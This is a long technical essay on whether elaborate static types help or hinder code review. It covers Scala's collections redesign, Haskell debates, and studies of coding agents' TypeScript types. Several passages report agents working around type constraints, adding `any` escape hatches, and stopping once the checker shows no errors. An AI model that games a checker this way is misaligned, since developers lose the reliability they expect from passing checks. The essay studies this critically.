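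Four students who had just taken a two-week introduction to Agda got further with the task than the experts. They used almost none of the advanced features, and their programs contained few or no proofs. The study gives a clear example of a type that excludes a case the program has to handle, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two groups. There were only three experts, and they were designing programs that they could later prove correct. Backx and colleagues write that both groups had the same amount of time, but they also report that the first two experts had 45 minutes for the task and later participants had 60.

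The experts also had trouble reading types that other people had written. Function composition, which feeds the result of one function into another, has a short and familiar type: given a function from B to C and one from A to B, it produces one from A to C. Agda's standard library uses a more general version that also covers functions whose result type depends on the value they receive. Backx and colleagues call this version "hardly recognisable". One expert liked how widely such definitions apply but found them painful to adapt to a particular case.

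Programmers who use statically typed functional languages get a lot of help from types. Lubin and Chasins (2021), in *How Statically-Typed Functional Programmers Write Code*, studied 30 programming sessions in languages such as Haskell, OCaml and Elm. Many programmers wrote the types first, as a plan, and used the compiler's errors as a to-do list. One programmer who was stuck on an error involving a complex nested type added a type signature to a function to get a more specific message. Another added signatures to test assumptions about expressions, and deleted them once the errors were gone.

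A type that was easy to work with while writing the code can still be hard to review. The author learns what the type does by trying things out and seeing what the compiler rejects, but the reviewer sees only the final version, possibly without the signatures that the author found useful along the way.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared how people review the same change written with plain types and with elaborate ones. Reviewing differs from finding the cause of a compiler error, where the programmer knows that something is wrong, has a message to start from, and can tell when the problem is solved. A reviewer has to decide whether anything is wrong at all in code that has already passed the type checker.

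Researchers could run such an experiment by preparing two versions of each change that do the same thing when the program runs. The dotted paths from earlier provide an example. Suppose a change adds a function that fills in one field of a form:

```ts
// plain version
type FieldPath =
  "id" | "user" | "user.name" | "user.address" | "user.address.city";

// elaborate version
type FieldPath = Paths<Account>;
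```

Both versions accept the same five paths, and both wrongly include `user` and `user.address`, which are whole objects, not fields that someone can fill in. A reviewer can see `"user"` in the plain version's list, but in the elaborate version has to open `Paths` and notice that it adds the name of every object as well as the paths inside it.

That example favours the plain type. Others would favour the elaborate one, such as a change that renames `city` but leaves the old name in the handwritten list. With the elaborate type, the checker would also reject some mistakes before a reviewer saw them, as it did with the missing join in Diesel. A study that tested only mistakes that compile in both versions would leave out the main benefit of elaborate types.

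A fairer method would put the same mistakes into both versions, have reviewers examine whatever the checker accepted, and count the mistakes that got past both. In an invented example with 100 mistakes, the checker catches 20 with plain types and reviewers find half of the other 80, so 40 remain. With elaborate types the checker catches 40, but reviewers find only a third of the other 60, so 40 still remain. The elaborate types would then have gained nothing overall, even though the checker caught twice as many mistakes.

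The researchers would show each reviewer one randomly assigned version of a change. They would need to include some correct changes to measure how often reviewers object to code that is fine. They should also time each review and ask the reviewer which values the changed function accepts, since people can approve correct code without understanding it. Some reviewers should read the code on a web page and others in an editor, where the pop-up for `FieldPath` would list all five paths and might remove most of the difference between the versions. Another group could use an AI assistant to explain the types.

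Ferdowsi describes an experiment that shows part of this is feasible. Coblenz and colleagues randomly assigned 428 students to complete a Rust assignment with either the standard library or a wrapper that relaxed the ownership rules. Students with the wrapper reported taking about a third as long and were about 2.4 times as likely to finish. The experiment varied the strictness of the type system while keeping the assignment the same, though it tested writing code rather than reviewing it.

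A review experiment would probably need to be large too. With 50 attempts in each condition, as in the Argus study, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference about as large as 50% versus 76%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a difference of 50% versus 60%, they would need nearly 400 reviews of each version, assuming the reviews are independent.

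## What happened with elaborate types in Scala and Haskell

Nobody has run that review experiment, but Scala's history includes a rough before-and-after comparison. Version 2.13, released in 2019, replaced an elaborate type in the standard library with several plain ones that do almost the same job. Haskell programmers have disagreed for years about whether to avoid elaborate types throughout their programs.

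### Mapping over a string

In Scala, `map` applies a function to every item in a collection and gathers the results in a new collection. Programmers can treat a string as a collection of characters, so they can map over it too:

```scala
"foo".map(c => c.toUpper)  // result: "FOO"
"foo".map(c => c.toInt)    // result: Vector(102, 111, 111)
```

When `map` applies `c => c.toUpper` to a string, each character becomes another character, so the results can form a new string. The function `c => c.toInt` turns each character into its numeric code, and since a string can't hold numbers, `map` returns another kind of sequence. The type checker has to determine which type `map` returns, because the next line may use the result as a string.

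Other collections raise the same problem. A `BitSet` is a compact set that can hold only whole numbers. Adding one to each number gives another `BitSet`, but turning each number into text gives an ordinary set. A `TreeMap` stores values under sorted keys. When a function is applied to each of its entries, the type of the result depends on what the function returns. If it returns key-value pairs whose keys can be sorted, the result is another `TreeMap`. If the keys can't be sorted, the result is an unsorted `Map`. If the function returns anything else, the result is an `Iterable`, the most general type of collection.

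Before version 2.13, a single elaborate signature handled all these cases. For strings it looked like this:

```scala
def map[B, That](f: Char => B)(implicit bf: CanBuildFrom[String, B, That]): That
```

The programmer passes the function `f`, which takes a character and returns a `B`. The return type, after the last colon, is `That`. But `That` is only a type parameter, and the programmer doesn't normally fill it in. The compiler gets it from `bf`, an implicit argument that it has to find by searching. A `CanBuildFrom[String, B, That]` is an object that can build a `That` out of items of type `B` when the original collection was a string. Finding one settles the return type:

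```scala
// "foo".map(c => c.toInt)
//   the function returns an Int        -> B is Int
//   the compiler searches for a CanBuildFrom[String, Int, That]
//   it finds one that builds an IndexedSeq[Int]
// result: IndexedSeq[Int]
```

A reader has to repeat this search to know what `map` returns, and the signature doesn't list the candidates. Richard-Foy, who worked on the redesign at the Scala Center, called `CanBuildFrom` "probably the most infamous abstraction of the current collections".

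`CanBuildFrom` was meant to reduce duplicated code. Odersky and Spoon explain in *The Architecture of Scala Collections* that the library offers many operations on many types of collection. Writing each operation separately for each type would have produced an enormous amount of code, most of it copied. With `CanBuildFrom`, one definition of `map` could serve nearly all the collection types.

### The signature in the documentation

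Zeiger, in *Scala 2.13 Collections Rework*, wrote that the real signature was "so inscrutable to beginners" that the documentation showed a simplified one. For a list of items of type `A`, it was:

```scala
def map[B](f: A => B): List[B]
```

This plain type describes what usually happens for lists, but it appeared only in the documentation. Editor suggestions and error messages for `map` still contained `CanBuildFrom` and `That`.

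Richard-Foy, in *Scala 2.13's Collections*, thought that the simplified signatures probably made the confusion worse. The one for `TreeMap` was wrong. It gave the result as `TreeMap[B]`, which can't exist because a `TreeMap` needs both a key type and a value type. It also described the function `f` as taking a key, when it takes a key together with its value. The documentation used the same template for every collection, and it didn't suit `TreeMap`. A plain summary of an elaborate type is easy to read, but the reader has to trust that it is accurate.

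### Several plain signatures

The redesign gave `map` several definitions, called overloads, which have the same name but different parameter types. Richard-Foy's 2017 post gives these two for strings:

```scala
def map(f: Char => Char): String
def map[B](f: Char => B): Seq[B]
```

If the function returns characters, the compiler chooses the more specific overload and the result is a `String`; otherwise, only the general overload applies and the result is a sequence. `TreeMap` has three overloads, one for each possible result. The documentation can now show the real signatures.

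For the callers in these examples, the plain types are as precise as the elaborate one. When a program converts a string to capitals, the type checker still types the result as a string. The elaborate type was useful because it distinguished a few cases, and the library's developers could write those cases out.

The signatures became simpler partly because the compiler had improved. A few years earlier, these overloads wouldn't have worked well, because the compiler needed a declared type for `c` in `c => c.toUpper` before it could choose between them. Everyone would have had to write `(c: Char) => c.toUpper`. According to the release notes for Scala 2.12 (2016), programmers could now leave the type out. In both overloads for strings, `f` takes a `Char`, so the compiler can infer the type of `c` before it chooses.

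The library's developers also took on extra work. They divided the collections into four groups, by whether a collection has one type parameter (like a list) or two (like a map from keys to values), and whether it is sorted. Each group has its own version of `map`, which brings back some of the repetition that `CanBuildFrom` was meant to avoid. But the old library was complicated for its developers too. Zeiger counted 37 supertypes above the ordinary `List`, and described setting up the implicit arguments for a new collection as tricky.

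### What Scala lost and what it kept

The old design let programmers override the compiler's choice of result. Suppose a program has a list of numbers and needs a table from which it can look up their squares. Mapping over the list normally gives a list of pairs. The program could convert that list into a table afterwards, but building a large list only to discard it is wasteful. In Scala 2.12, a programmer could avoid this with `breakOut`:

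```scala
val xs = List(1, 2, 3)

// Scala 2.12
val squares: Map[Int, Int] = xs.map(x => (x, x * x))(collection.breakOut)

// Scala 2.13
val squares: Map[Int, Int] = xs.view.map(x => (x, x * x)).to(Map)
```

`breakOut` replaces the implicit argument and makes the compiler ignore the original collection's type and build whatever type the programmer declared on the left. Readers had to know about the hidden argument to understand the line. In the 2.13 version, `view` postpones the work and `to(Map)` then builds the table directly. Zeiger says this performs the same as `breakOut`, and each step is visible in the code.

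Replacing `CanBuildFrom` in existing programs was harder. In the forum thread *2.13.x migration and source compatibility*, maintainers who supported several versions of Scala complained that they couldn't safely switch to views because they doubted that views worked correctly in the older versions. Engineers moving Twitter's libraries to a test release reported in *Experience of migrating to 2.13.x* that they had trouble creating a builder for a general sequence from scratch. But O'Reilly's *Chapter 14. The Scala Collections Library* notes that most older code recompiled without changes. Both accounts are plausible, since most programmers who called `map` never mentioned `CanBuildFrom`, while people who wrote libraries often had to.

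The redesign did not completely eliminate the elaborate type. `Future.sequence` takes a collection of futures, which are values that haven't arrived yet, and returns a single future containing a collection of the same kind, such as a list if it was given a list. It should also work with collection types that other programmers define later, and its author can't write overloads for those in advance.

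In 2017, Richard-Foy wrote that the team was still experimenting but had so far left implicit builders out of the collections. He thought most code of this kind could do without them, for example if callers passed in the builder. The finished library has them anyway. Scala's reference page for `BuildFrom` lists three type parameters, for the original collection, the new items and the result, just like `CanBuildFrom`. The compiler can find a `BuildFrom` for every collection type. The elaborate type no longer appears in the signatures that beginners see, but it remains available to people writing general-purpose code. In *Migrating to Scala 2.13*, Richard-Foy recommends `BuildFrom` only for rebuilding the same kind of collection, and the simpler `Factory` for everything else.

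The evidence that these changes helped readers is the opinion of the people who made them. Richard-Foy wrote, "We believe that the new API is simpler to understand," but reported no test on users. Part of the claim is clear without a test, because the new signatures state the return type, while the old one leaves the compiler to search for it.

### A list that carries its length

Haskell's elaborate types often express facts that no ordinary type can. The usual small example is the list with its length in its type. For comparison, this function joins two ordinary lists:

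```haskell
append :: [a] -> [a] -> [a]
append []      w = w
append (x : v) w = x : append v w
```

The signature means that `append` takes two lists of `a` and returns a third. If the first list is empty, the result is the second list, `w`. Otherwise, the function removes the first item `x`, joins the remaining list `v` to `w`, and puts `x` back in front. If a programmer forgets to put `x` back, the program still compiles but silently discards the entire first list.

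The version below, adapted from Eisenberg's dissertation, prevents that mistake:

```haskell
data Nat = Zero | Succ Nat

data Vec a (n :: Nat) where
  Nil  :: Vec a Zero
  Cons :: a -> Vec a n -> Vec a (Succ n)

type family (n :: Nat) + (m :: Nat) :: Nat where
  Zero   + m = m
  Succ n + m = Succ (n + m)

append :: Vec a n -> Vec a m -> Vec a (n + m)
append Nil        w = w
append (Cons x v) w = Cons x (append v w)
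```

`Vec a n` is a list of *n* items of type `a`, `Cons` adds an item to the front, and `Succ n` means one more than *n*. If the programmer forgets `Cons x`, the result is one item short and the compiler rejects the function. But the compiler checks only the number of items, so a version that returned them in the wrong order could still compile.

The body of `append` has hardly changed, but the signature now depends on a small program for addition. The costs increase as soon as a function does something slightly different. This one takes items from two lists alternately, by swapping the lists at each step:

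```haskell
interleave :: Vec a n -> Vec a m -> Vec a (n + m)
interleave Nil        w = w
interleave (Cons x v) w = Cons x (interleave w v)
```

The function is correct, but the compiler rejects it. If `v` has *k* items, the last line produces a list of length 1 + (*m* + *k*), while the signature requires 1 + (*k* + *m*). A reader can see that these are equal, but the compiler has only the two equations in the type family, which don't establish that the order of addition is irrelevant. The resulting error is about the two sums, although the function interleaves the lists correctly.

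To satisfy the compiler, the programmer has to prove that the order doesn't matter by writing another recursive function. Haskell also has to evaluate such proofs when the program runs, which Eisenberg calls "somewhat unfortunate". Some lengths also aren't known in advance. The type of a function that removes negative numbers from a list can't specify the length of the result, because that depends on the numbers. The function can only return a list of unknown length, which other code then has to unpack.

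### Simple Haskell, Boring Haskell and the replies

Many Haskell programmers concluded that features like these are more trouble than they are worth in ordinary commercial software. Michael Snoyman, then vice president of engineering at FP Complete, wrote the best-known statement of this view, the Boring Haskell Manifesto, in 2018. He proposed that companies use "a simple, well-defined subset of Haskell's language and ecosystem" and choose features by their ratio of power to weight, where weight includes the time needed to learn a feature and the continuing effort of thinking about it. His example of a good ratio is the sum type, a plain list of alternatives, which most people understand almost immediately.

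A website for the Simple Haskell initiative argues that "Fancy Haskell is costly to teams" because it takes longer to understand and fewer people can work on it. It also advises against anything whose complexity will spread through the rest of a program. Kazak (2021) went much further in *Why exactly I want Boring Haskell to happen*, proposing to split Haskell into two languages with separate compilers.

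In *The types got you*, Karpov (2019) wrote that in the previous year's consulting projects "we have witnessed the high cost of entirely incidental complexity many times over". He questioned whether programmers who use advanced types catch more bugs or only think they do. He admitted that his evidence was anecdotal, and his complaint was not only about types, since he saw the same teams reinvent existing tools in Haskell. Companies may also be more likely to hire a consultant when a project is in trouble, so he may have seen more failures than most.

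Opponents of these restrictions reply that a complicated problem stays complicated in a simpler language. If the types can't rule out an impossible case, the programmer has to write code for it anyway, often a line that stops the program with an error. They also think a team can teach newcomers the advanced features. The camps differ less than their slogans suggest, because Snoyman's recommended set of features is broad enough to include type families.

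Training solves part of the problem. *A Couple Million Lines of Haskell* (Duncan, 2026) describes the code at Mercury, a financial technology company where most engineers had never written Haskell before they joined. Mercury gets them productive in six to eight weeks, which suggests that unfamiliar notation needn't hold people back for long. It doesn't show that they can read elaborate types quickly, because Mercury tries to keep those types away from most of them.

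Much of the safety that Duncan values comes from plain types. At Mercury, some database changes must always go together with a notification. Programmers used to be able to save the change and forget the notification. A simplified version of the company's solution has three functions:

```haskell
record :: Transaction -> Transact ()
emit   :: Event -> Transact ()
commit :: Transact a -> IO a
```

`record` and `emit` only add actions to a list. The program can't run them until it calls `commit`, which saves the changes and publishes the events together. The compiler prevents programmers from saving a change by itself, even though no type here computes another type. Good design made an elaborate type unnecessary here, as it did in Scala's new collections.

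Duncan advises using types to prevent mistakes that would corrupt data without anyone noticing. If a mistake would cause an obvious error straight away, he thinks a runtime check may be enough. When elaborate types spread too far, he has seen people submit changes to parts of the program they don't normally work on, full of type annotations copied from a neighbouring file just to make the compiler accept them. Mercury's reviewers treat such changes as a sign that the types are causing trouble.

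### Where programmers found no plain substitute

Some of Mercury's internal libraries nevertheless use GADTs and type families to track which state a transaction is in. A mistake there could send money to the wrong place, and Duncan calls the complexity "absolutely essential". A few specialists maintain these libraries, while everyone else sees what he describes as "five normal functions with normal types". Mercury finds the elaborate types worthwhile, but Duncan doesn't say whether anyone tried a separate plain type for each state, so a simpler design might also have worked.

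A clearer example is servant, a Haskell library for web services, in which the programmer describes a service as a type:

```haskell
type PersonAPI = "person" :> Capture "id" Int :> Get '[JSON] Person

-- the server must supply a function of type: Int -> Handler Person
```

This type describes a service that takes a web address such as `/person/36`, reads the number at the end, and returns a `Person` as JSON. The servant library uses this description to compute the type of the function the server needs. Related tools generate documentation and client libraries in other languages from the same description. If someone changes the `Int` to text, the compiler rejects the old server function, and the documentation changes too.

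*Fancy Haskell* (2019), a post by a working Haskell engineer, defends servant on these grounds. It accepts that the error messages can be "a massive headache" but argues that for some libraries "an adequate alternative doesn't exist". Another of its examples is lens, a library for changing a value deep inside nested records, a task for which Haskell had no good built-in notation. The claim about servant is slightly too strong, because the post also says that simpler web frameworks could produce the same documentation and client libraries, though only with a lot of manual work. A team would also have to keep the results consistent by hand.

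Even critics of servant can depend on it. *Enterprise Haskell at H-E-B* (Miller, 2026) describes nearly a million lines of Haskell at a Texas supermarket company. Miller thinks of a project as having a complexity budget, a limit on how much of the language a new employee must learn before contributing. He complains that servant uses up the whole budget on what managers regard as plumbing, and that extending it leads to "inscrutable errors". Yet he lists it among the libraries his company's services depend on. The company can discourage elaborate types in its own code, but it still has to work with those in the libraries it needs.

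Servant and Scala's `BuildFrom` may have survived because both compute a type from something that another programmer will write later. No list could cover every web service that someone might build with servant, or every future type of collection that someone might pass to `Future.sequence`. Scala's `map` on a string was different because all the possible results could be listed, so overloads were enough. As with the dotted paths, the plain alternative to computing the type is to write out the result by hand.

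Miller would accept type-level guarantees that turn a leak of encrypted personal data into a compile error, but he doubts the value of using type families to combine four similar data formats just because a team is tired of repetitive code. He also suggests judging a Haskell project by how much of it will break with the next compiler upgrade. Code that computes types may be especially likely to break. A commenter in the forum thread *Type-level programming is still programming* said that, as far as they knew, Haskell's main compiler doesn't guarantee the order in which it evaluates types, and that the order has changed between releases.

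These judgements all come from experienced programmers, who are not a fair sample. Duncan and Miller work on large systems that have lasted for years, and people are less likely to write about projects that elaborate types ruined. Miller does describe two teams at his company that gave up on Haskell for reasons other than types. One had a severe memory problem that nobody on the team knew how to fix, and the other lost the engineers who had championed the language.

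Miller thinks coding agents strengthen the case for Haskell, because its compiler can reject an agent's made-up code before anyone runs it. But he warns that when an agent translates a library from Go, which has a much simpler type system, the result may not take full advantage of Haskell's types "without clever prompting".

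## Whether coding agents write more elaborate types than people

Miller worried that agents would use too little of Haskell's type system. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026), which seems to be the only direct comparison of agents' types with people's, suggests the opposite for TypeScript. It found that agents' pull requests contained about twice as many kinds of advanced type feature as people's, and nine times as many additions of the escape hatch `any`. But the study did not measure how hard the types are to read, and the two groups of pull requests differ in other ways that could explain part of the result.

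### How the study chose its pull requests

The data come from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests written by coding agents on GitHub. It has 932,791 requests up to 1 August 2025, from OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). Lee and colleagues started from 5,080 requests by people and a smaller AIDev set of 33,596 agent requests. The smaller set covers projects with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

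The researchers wanted only pull requests that change types, but having a language model read every request would have cost too much. They first filtered the requests with a program that searches for text patterns. It kept requests that changed a TypeScript file and had either type syntax in the changed code or a word such as "generic" or "nullable" in the title or description. Extra rules removed false matches such as `type="button"`, which describes a button on a web page. GPT-4o then read the remaining requests and decided which were about types, and a second GPT-4o agent checked each decision.

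| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 33,596 | 5,080 |
| After the text search | 1,083 | 655 |
| After GPT-4o | 545 | 269 |

The paper labels the top row "TypeScript", but 33,596 is the size of the whole set across all languages, so the table doesn't show what share of the TypeScript requests survived.

Two researchers labelled 50 TypeScript requests by hand to test the filter. The text search found 85% of the type-related ones and classified 74% of all requests correctly. GPT-4o made no mistakes, although an error rate of a few per cent could easily go undetected in a sample of 50. A bigger limitation is that the filter keeps requests in which types are prominent, so it might exclude a request in which an agent adds one elaborate type to 500 lines of other code. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that text patterns can miss deeply nested generics, which are among the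 hardest types to read.

### The two effect sizes

| Author of the request | Average number of kinds of advanced type feature |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.74 |
| Cursor | 5.96 |
| Devin | 5.79 |
| GitHub Copilot | 5.57 |
| OpenAI Codex | 5.50 |
| People | 2.66 |

The agents are close together and all far above people. Claude Code's lead may not mean much because its sample is small. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) counted only 459 Claude Code pull requests in the same dataset, before any filtering for types.

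Lee and colleagues report a very large gap between agents and people, with a Cohen's *d* of 1.45. This is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual cases vary. If both groups followed bell curves, a random agent request would have more kinds of feature than a random human one about 85% of the time.

Agent requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, and human requests 0.24 times, but *d* was only 0.32. On the same assumption, the agent request would have more additions about 59% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

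A ninefold difference can be a small effect if the counts vary widely. Dividing the gap between the averages by the effect size, 0.32, gives a standard deviation of about 6, nearly three times the agents' average. Since a count can't be negative, a few requests must add `any` many times while most add it rarely or never. For example, if 92 out of 100 requests added none and the other eight added 27 each, the average would be 2.16. So an agent's request isn't necessarily nine times as likely to contain `any`. Among the agents, Cursor added `any` about two and a half times as often as it removed it, while Copilot tended to remove it.

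The *d* of 1.45 also seems inconsistent with the reported p-value. Lee and colleagues report a p-value below 0.000055, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. But with 545 and 269 requests and an effect this large, the p-value should be smaller by dozens of orders of magnitude. The reported value would fit a test with only about 20 observations in each group. Perhaps the test compared how often agents and people used each kind of feature, instead of comparing individual requests. In that case, the averages would still hold, but 1.45 wouldn't describe how much the requests differ, and the 85% above wouldn't apply.

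### What the feature count leaves out

The count of advanced features includes type assertions and non-null assertions, which switch off a type check. A non-null assertion is an exclamation mark that makes the checker assume a value isn't missing. The total therefore combines types that a reader has to work out with constructs that are easy to read.

It also counts kinds of feature, however simple or complicated each use is. Suppose a count included every construct named in these comments:

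```ts
const people = new Map<string, Person>();  // generic
const ada = people.get("ada")!;            // non-null assertion
const guest = JSON.parse(text) as Person;  // type assertion
type Id = string | number;                 // union

type DeepUnwrap<T> =                       // generic
  T extends Promise<infer Inner>           // conditional type, infer
    ? DeepUnwrap<Inner> : T;
```

The first four lines would score four, although a TypeScript programmer can read each at a glance. `DeepUnwrap` would score three. A request with ten nested conditional types would score no higher than a request with one.

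Lee and colleagues write that agents use a broader set of advanced constructs "even when those constructs may not be necessary". The figures support the claim about breadth, but the claim about necessity is untested because nobody checked whether a plainer type would have done the same job.

### Size, tasks and projects

Lee and colleagues found that agents used every feature examined, safe or unsafe, more often than people did. This would be expected if the agents' requests simply contained more new TypeScript, because a longer change has room for more kinds of feature. The researchers report no control for size, although they had the number of changed lines and gave it to GPT-4o as part of the filtering.

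In the unfiltered data, however, Pham and Ghaleb found a median of 90 changed lines in agents' requests and 88 in people's, and agents changed slightly fewer files. This makes size a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The medians cover all languages and include deleted lines, which can't introduce a type, and the 545 and 269 requests that passed the filter may be quite different from the rest.

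Agents and people also do different work. About 43% of the agents' pull requests in Pham and Ghaleb's data added features, compared with 28% of people's, and a new feature often needs new types. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 18.8% of agents' pull requests improved tests, compared with 4.5% of people's. Programmers often use `any` and type assertions in tests, where an incomplete stand-in for real data is good enough.

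The requests also come from different sets of projects. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), which first described the data, reports that the human requests came from projects with at least 500 stars. The agent set later grew to include projects with as few as 101 stars, while the human set apparently stayed the same, since Pham and Ghaleb still report 6,618 human requests. Less popular projects may have looser rules about `any`, whoever writes the code.

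A few unusual projects can reverse a comparison like this. *AIRA* (2026), an audit of AI-written code, found 0.15 serious problems per TypeScript file in AI code and 0.32 in human code. But the human files came from only six projects, and one file accounted for 22 of their 32 problems. Without that file, the human rate fell to 0.10, below the AI rate. Lee and colleagues don't report matching requests by project or checking for such outliers.

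The comparison could also be biased if some of the human code was missing, which would make the human counts too low. The collection didn't include the details of the human changes, so Pham and Ghaleb had to download them from GitHub. Lee and colleagues don't describe how they got theirs.

Mislabelled requests would have the opposite effect, making the two groups seem more alike than they are. As *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) explains, Claude Code and Codex usually open pull requests under the developer's own account, so researchers have to identify agents' requests by other marks, such as branch names, and can mistake a request without them for a person's.

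### The acceptance figures

Lee and colleagues also report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' requests but only 25.3% of people's. They suggest that type problems in AI-written code may be accepted more easily in some contexts, but caution that the two groups may have worked on different tasks.

The rejection rates make this result hard to believe. Projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' requests and 2.6% of people's. Accepted and rejected requests together make up 88% of the agents' requests but only 28% of people's, so about 194 of the 269 human requests were neither accepted nor rejected. Among requests with a decision, projects accepted about 91% of people's and about 52% of the agents', which reverses the result.

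The undecided requests might still have been open, but open human requests are rare in the full data. Pham and Ghaleb found that 6,135 of the 6,618 had been closed. The acceptance rates from the original AIDev paper, which covers all languages, also suggest that something is wrong with the human figure:

| | Lee and colleagues | Li and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 60.3% | 65.3% |
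| Cursor | 50.6% | 51.4% |
| Claude Code | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Devin | 42.4% | 48.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 33.0% | 38.2% |
| People | 25.3% | 76.8% |

The rates for agents are within seven percentage points of each other, but the rates for people differ by more than 50.

Pham and Ghaleb's percentages imply that projects merged 5,081 of the human requests, and Lee and colleagues started with 5,080. This may be a coincidence. If it isn't, nearly all the human requests in the study had been accepted, and the 25.3% is a mistake. The comparison of types would be less reliable too, because it would compare human code that had passed review with agents' code that included hundreds of rejected requests.

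Even correct acceptance rates would be weak evidence of how lenient human reviewers are. In the original AIDev data, 58% of agents' pull requests and 75% of people's had no recorded review, although someone may have read them without leaving a comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests within the same projects and found that, among agents' requests with a recorded review, people alone reviewed 8%, AI tools alone reviewed 58%, and both reviewed the rest.

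### Evidence from other languages

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison using the agents of 2026, which are far more capable than those in the AIDev data. No one has published a count of elaborate types in Haskell, Scala or Rust code written by agents either.

The closest comparison is in Python. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (Temkulkiat, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2026) used a tool to grade each construct by the skill needed to understand it, on a six-level scale borrowed from language exams. Simple lists are at the lowest level, and metaclasses, which customise how Python creates classes, are at the highest. In 39 projects that both agents and people had contributed to, more than 88% of each group's constructs were basic. The top two levels made up about 1.5% of the agents' constructs and 1.4% of people's.

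This study compares code from the same projects and measures shares, which don't automatically rise with the length of a change, so it avoids two of the problems with the TypeScript study. Its result makes it less likely that agents generally prefer difficult constructs. But the tool doesn't grade types, and it also ignores how deeply constructs are nested. The averages also hide some demanding pull requests. In the wider set of agents' pull requests, 79 used unusually many advanced constructs, between 8 and 339 each.

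In functional languages, models have tended to write code that is too much like Java. *Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 721 programming puzzles in Haskell, OCaml and Scala. It found imperative patterns, such as variables that change as the program runs, in 94% of GPT-5's Scala programs and 88% of its Haskell programs. These percentages are probably too high, because the keyword search for Haskell also counted `let`, which is normal in Haskell. The puzzles came with the type signatures already written, so the models had little reason to design types. GPT-5 also ran with its reasoning turned off, so the results are weak evidence about a current agent working in a real project.

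Programmers' accounts are more recent but harder to generalise from. *LLMs Will Cheese Your Types*, by a programmer who works entirely in Haskell, describes agents that evade the constraints a type imposes. Armin Ronacher, writing about TypeScript in August 2025, found that agents wrote types but largely ignored them, and had little idea how to read the conditional types in some libraries. Both programmers complain about agents working around types, and neither says that agents write elaborate ones.

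Another Haskell programmer had a frontier model write a change of about 200 lines. One 24-line function, which turned a user's text into a safe value for a web request, included a step that could never have any effect. The programmer noticed only because an automatic check flagged a line that no test had run, and then rewrote the function with 15 fewer lines. The needless complexity was in ordinary code, since both versions had the same plain type, taking text and returning text.

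*Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation enables Rust as a full stack bioinformatics* (2026) describes agents translating scientific software from other languages into Rust. Unless prompted, the agents seldom used Rust's unsafe constructs, which allow operations the compiler can't check. Their first attempts tended to copy data needlessly. Copying is often the easiest way to satisfy Rust's ownership rules, because avoiding it can require more complicated types. The copying hints that agents prefer simpler solutions, but the researchers focused on speed and memory and didn't examine the types.

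### What a better study would measure

Researchers already have the data for a better comparison. *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, from October 2026, collected agents' pull requests and a random sample of up to 100 human pull requests from each project, and recorded how many lines each one added and deleted. It studied review comments, but the same design would work for types. For Haskell, the online index *Haskell Coding Agents* found 862 pull requests with an agent's mark in public projects in May 2026, or 11.4% of the total.

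Such a study should compare agents and people within the same project and on the same kind of task, and count features per hundred added lines. It could use the compiler's parser, which identifies how types are nested, instead of searching for text patterns. It should report computed types separately from ordinary generics and escape hatches.

Simply counting escape hatches can make deliberate ones look careless. In *AgenticTyper* (2026), for example, agents added types to old JavaScript projects and were told not to change what the programs did. If they couldn't fix a type error without doing so, they were supposed to suppress it and leave a comment explaining why. They were also supposed to mark real bugs for a person to look at.

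No single measure would show how hard a type is to read. Counting type parameters would catch TanStack Form's `FieldMeta`, which has 17, but miss `DeepUnwrap`, which is recursive but has only one. Checking only for recursion could miss `FieldMeta`. A study could also record how many other definitions a reader has to open to understand each type, and ask programmers to work out a sample of the types by hand.

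Researchers can't fully separate the agents' habits from the tasks people give them by studying pull requests from real projects. An experiment could do that by restoring each project to its state before a change that a person made, then giving several agents the same task. Programmers who don't know who wrote each version could then try to replace every elaborate type with a plain one that catches the same mistakes. They should also test the replacement against a later change, such as a renamed property.

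## Whether strict checking pushes agents towards elaborate types

If agents do write more elaborate types than people, type checkers may be part of the reason. An agent that has to make `tsc` pass must remove every error, and a more intricate type is one way to do that. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. In the best measurements so far, from November 2026, agents left to themselves rarely ran the checker.

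### From an error to an elaborate type

The argument starts with an agent editing code and rerunning `tsc` until no errors remain. If a user or a project's settings require this, the agent has to find an edit that clears each error. Some of these edits make the types more elaborate, and the checker's output gives the agent no reason to prefer a readable fix.

Encore's *AI agents love type errors* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, presents this loop as an argument for strict types, because a type error reaches the agent while it is still working. But the agent stops once it sees no more errors, so a problem the checker can't detect, such as an unreadable type, stays in the code.

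Agents don't always complete the loop. *Opera* (2026), which adds a second model to criticise an agent's work, gives an example from Proton's web software. A function had to accept any text and test whether it was one of a fixed set of mailbox labels. `tsc` reported two errors. The agent fixed one, then started searching other files while the other error kept appearing in the output. The list's type allowed only the labels themselves, so searching it for arbitrary text caused a type error. The critic suggested declaring the list as `readonly string[]`, a list of texts that the code can't change, which cleared the error and kept the type plain.

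### Three ways to clear one error

Suppose an agent writes a function that prints a property of an object, given the property's name:

```ts
function printProperty(obj: object, key: string) {
  console.log(obj[key]);  // error under strict settings
}
```

The type `object` doesn't specify any properties, and `key` could be any text, so the checker can't work out the type of `obj[key]`. The agent can correct the code with a modest constraint:

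```ts
function printProperty<T>(obj: T, key: keyof T) {
  console.log(obj[key]);
}
```

Now `key` must be the name of one of the object's properties. If `ada` is a `Person`, the checker accepts `printProperty(ada, "age")` and rejects the misspelt `printProperty(ada, "aeg")`. A reader has to know what `keyof` means but doesn't have to work anything out.

The agent could use an escape hatch instead:

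```ts
function printProperty(obj: any, key: string) {
  console.log(obj[key]);
}
```

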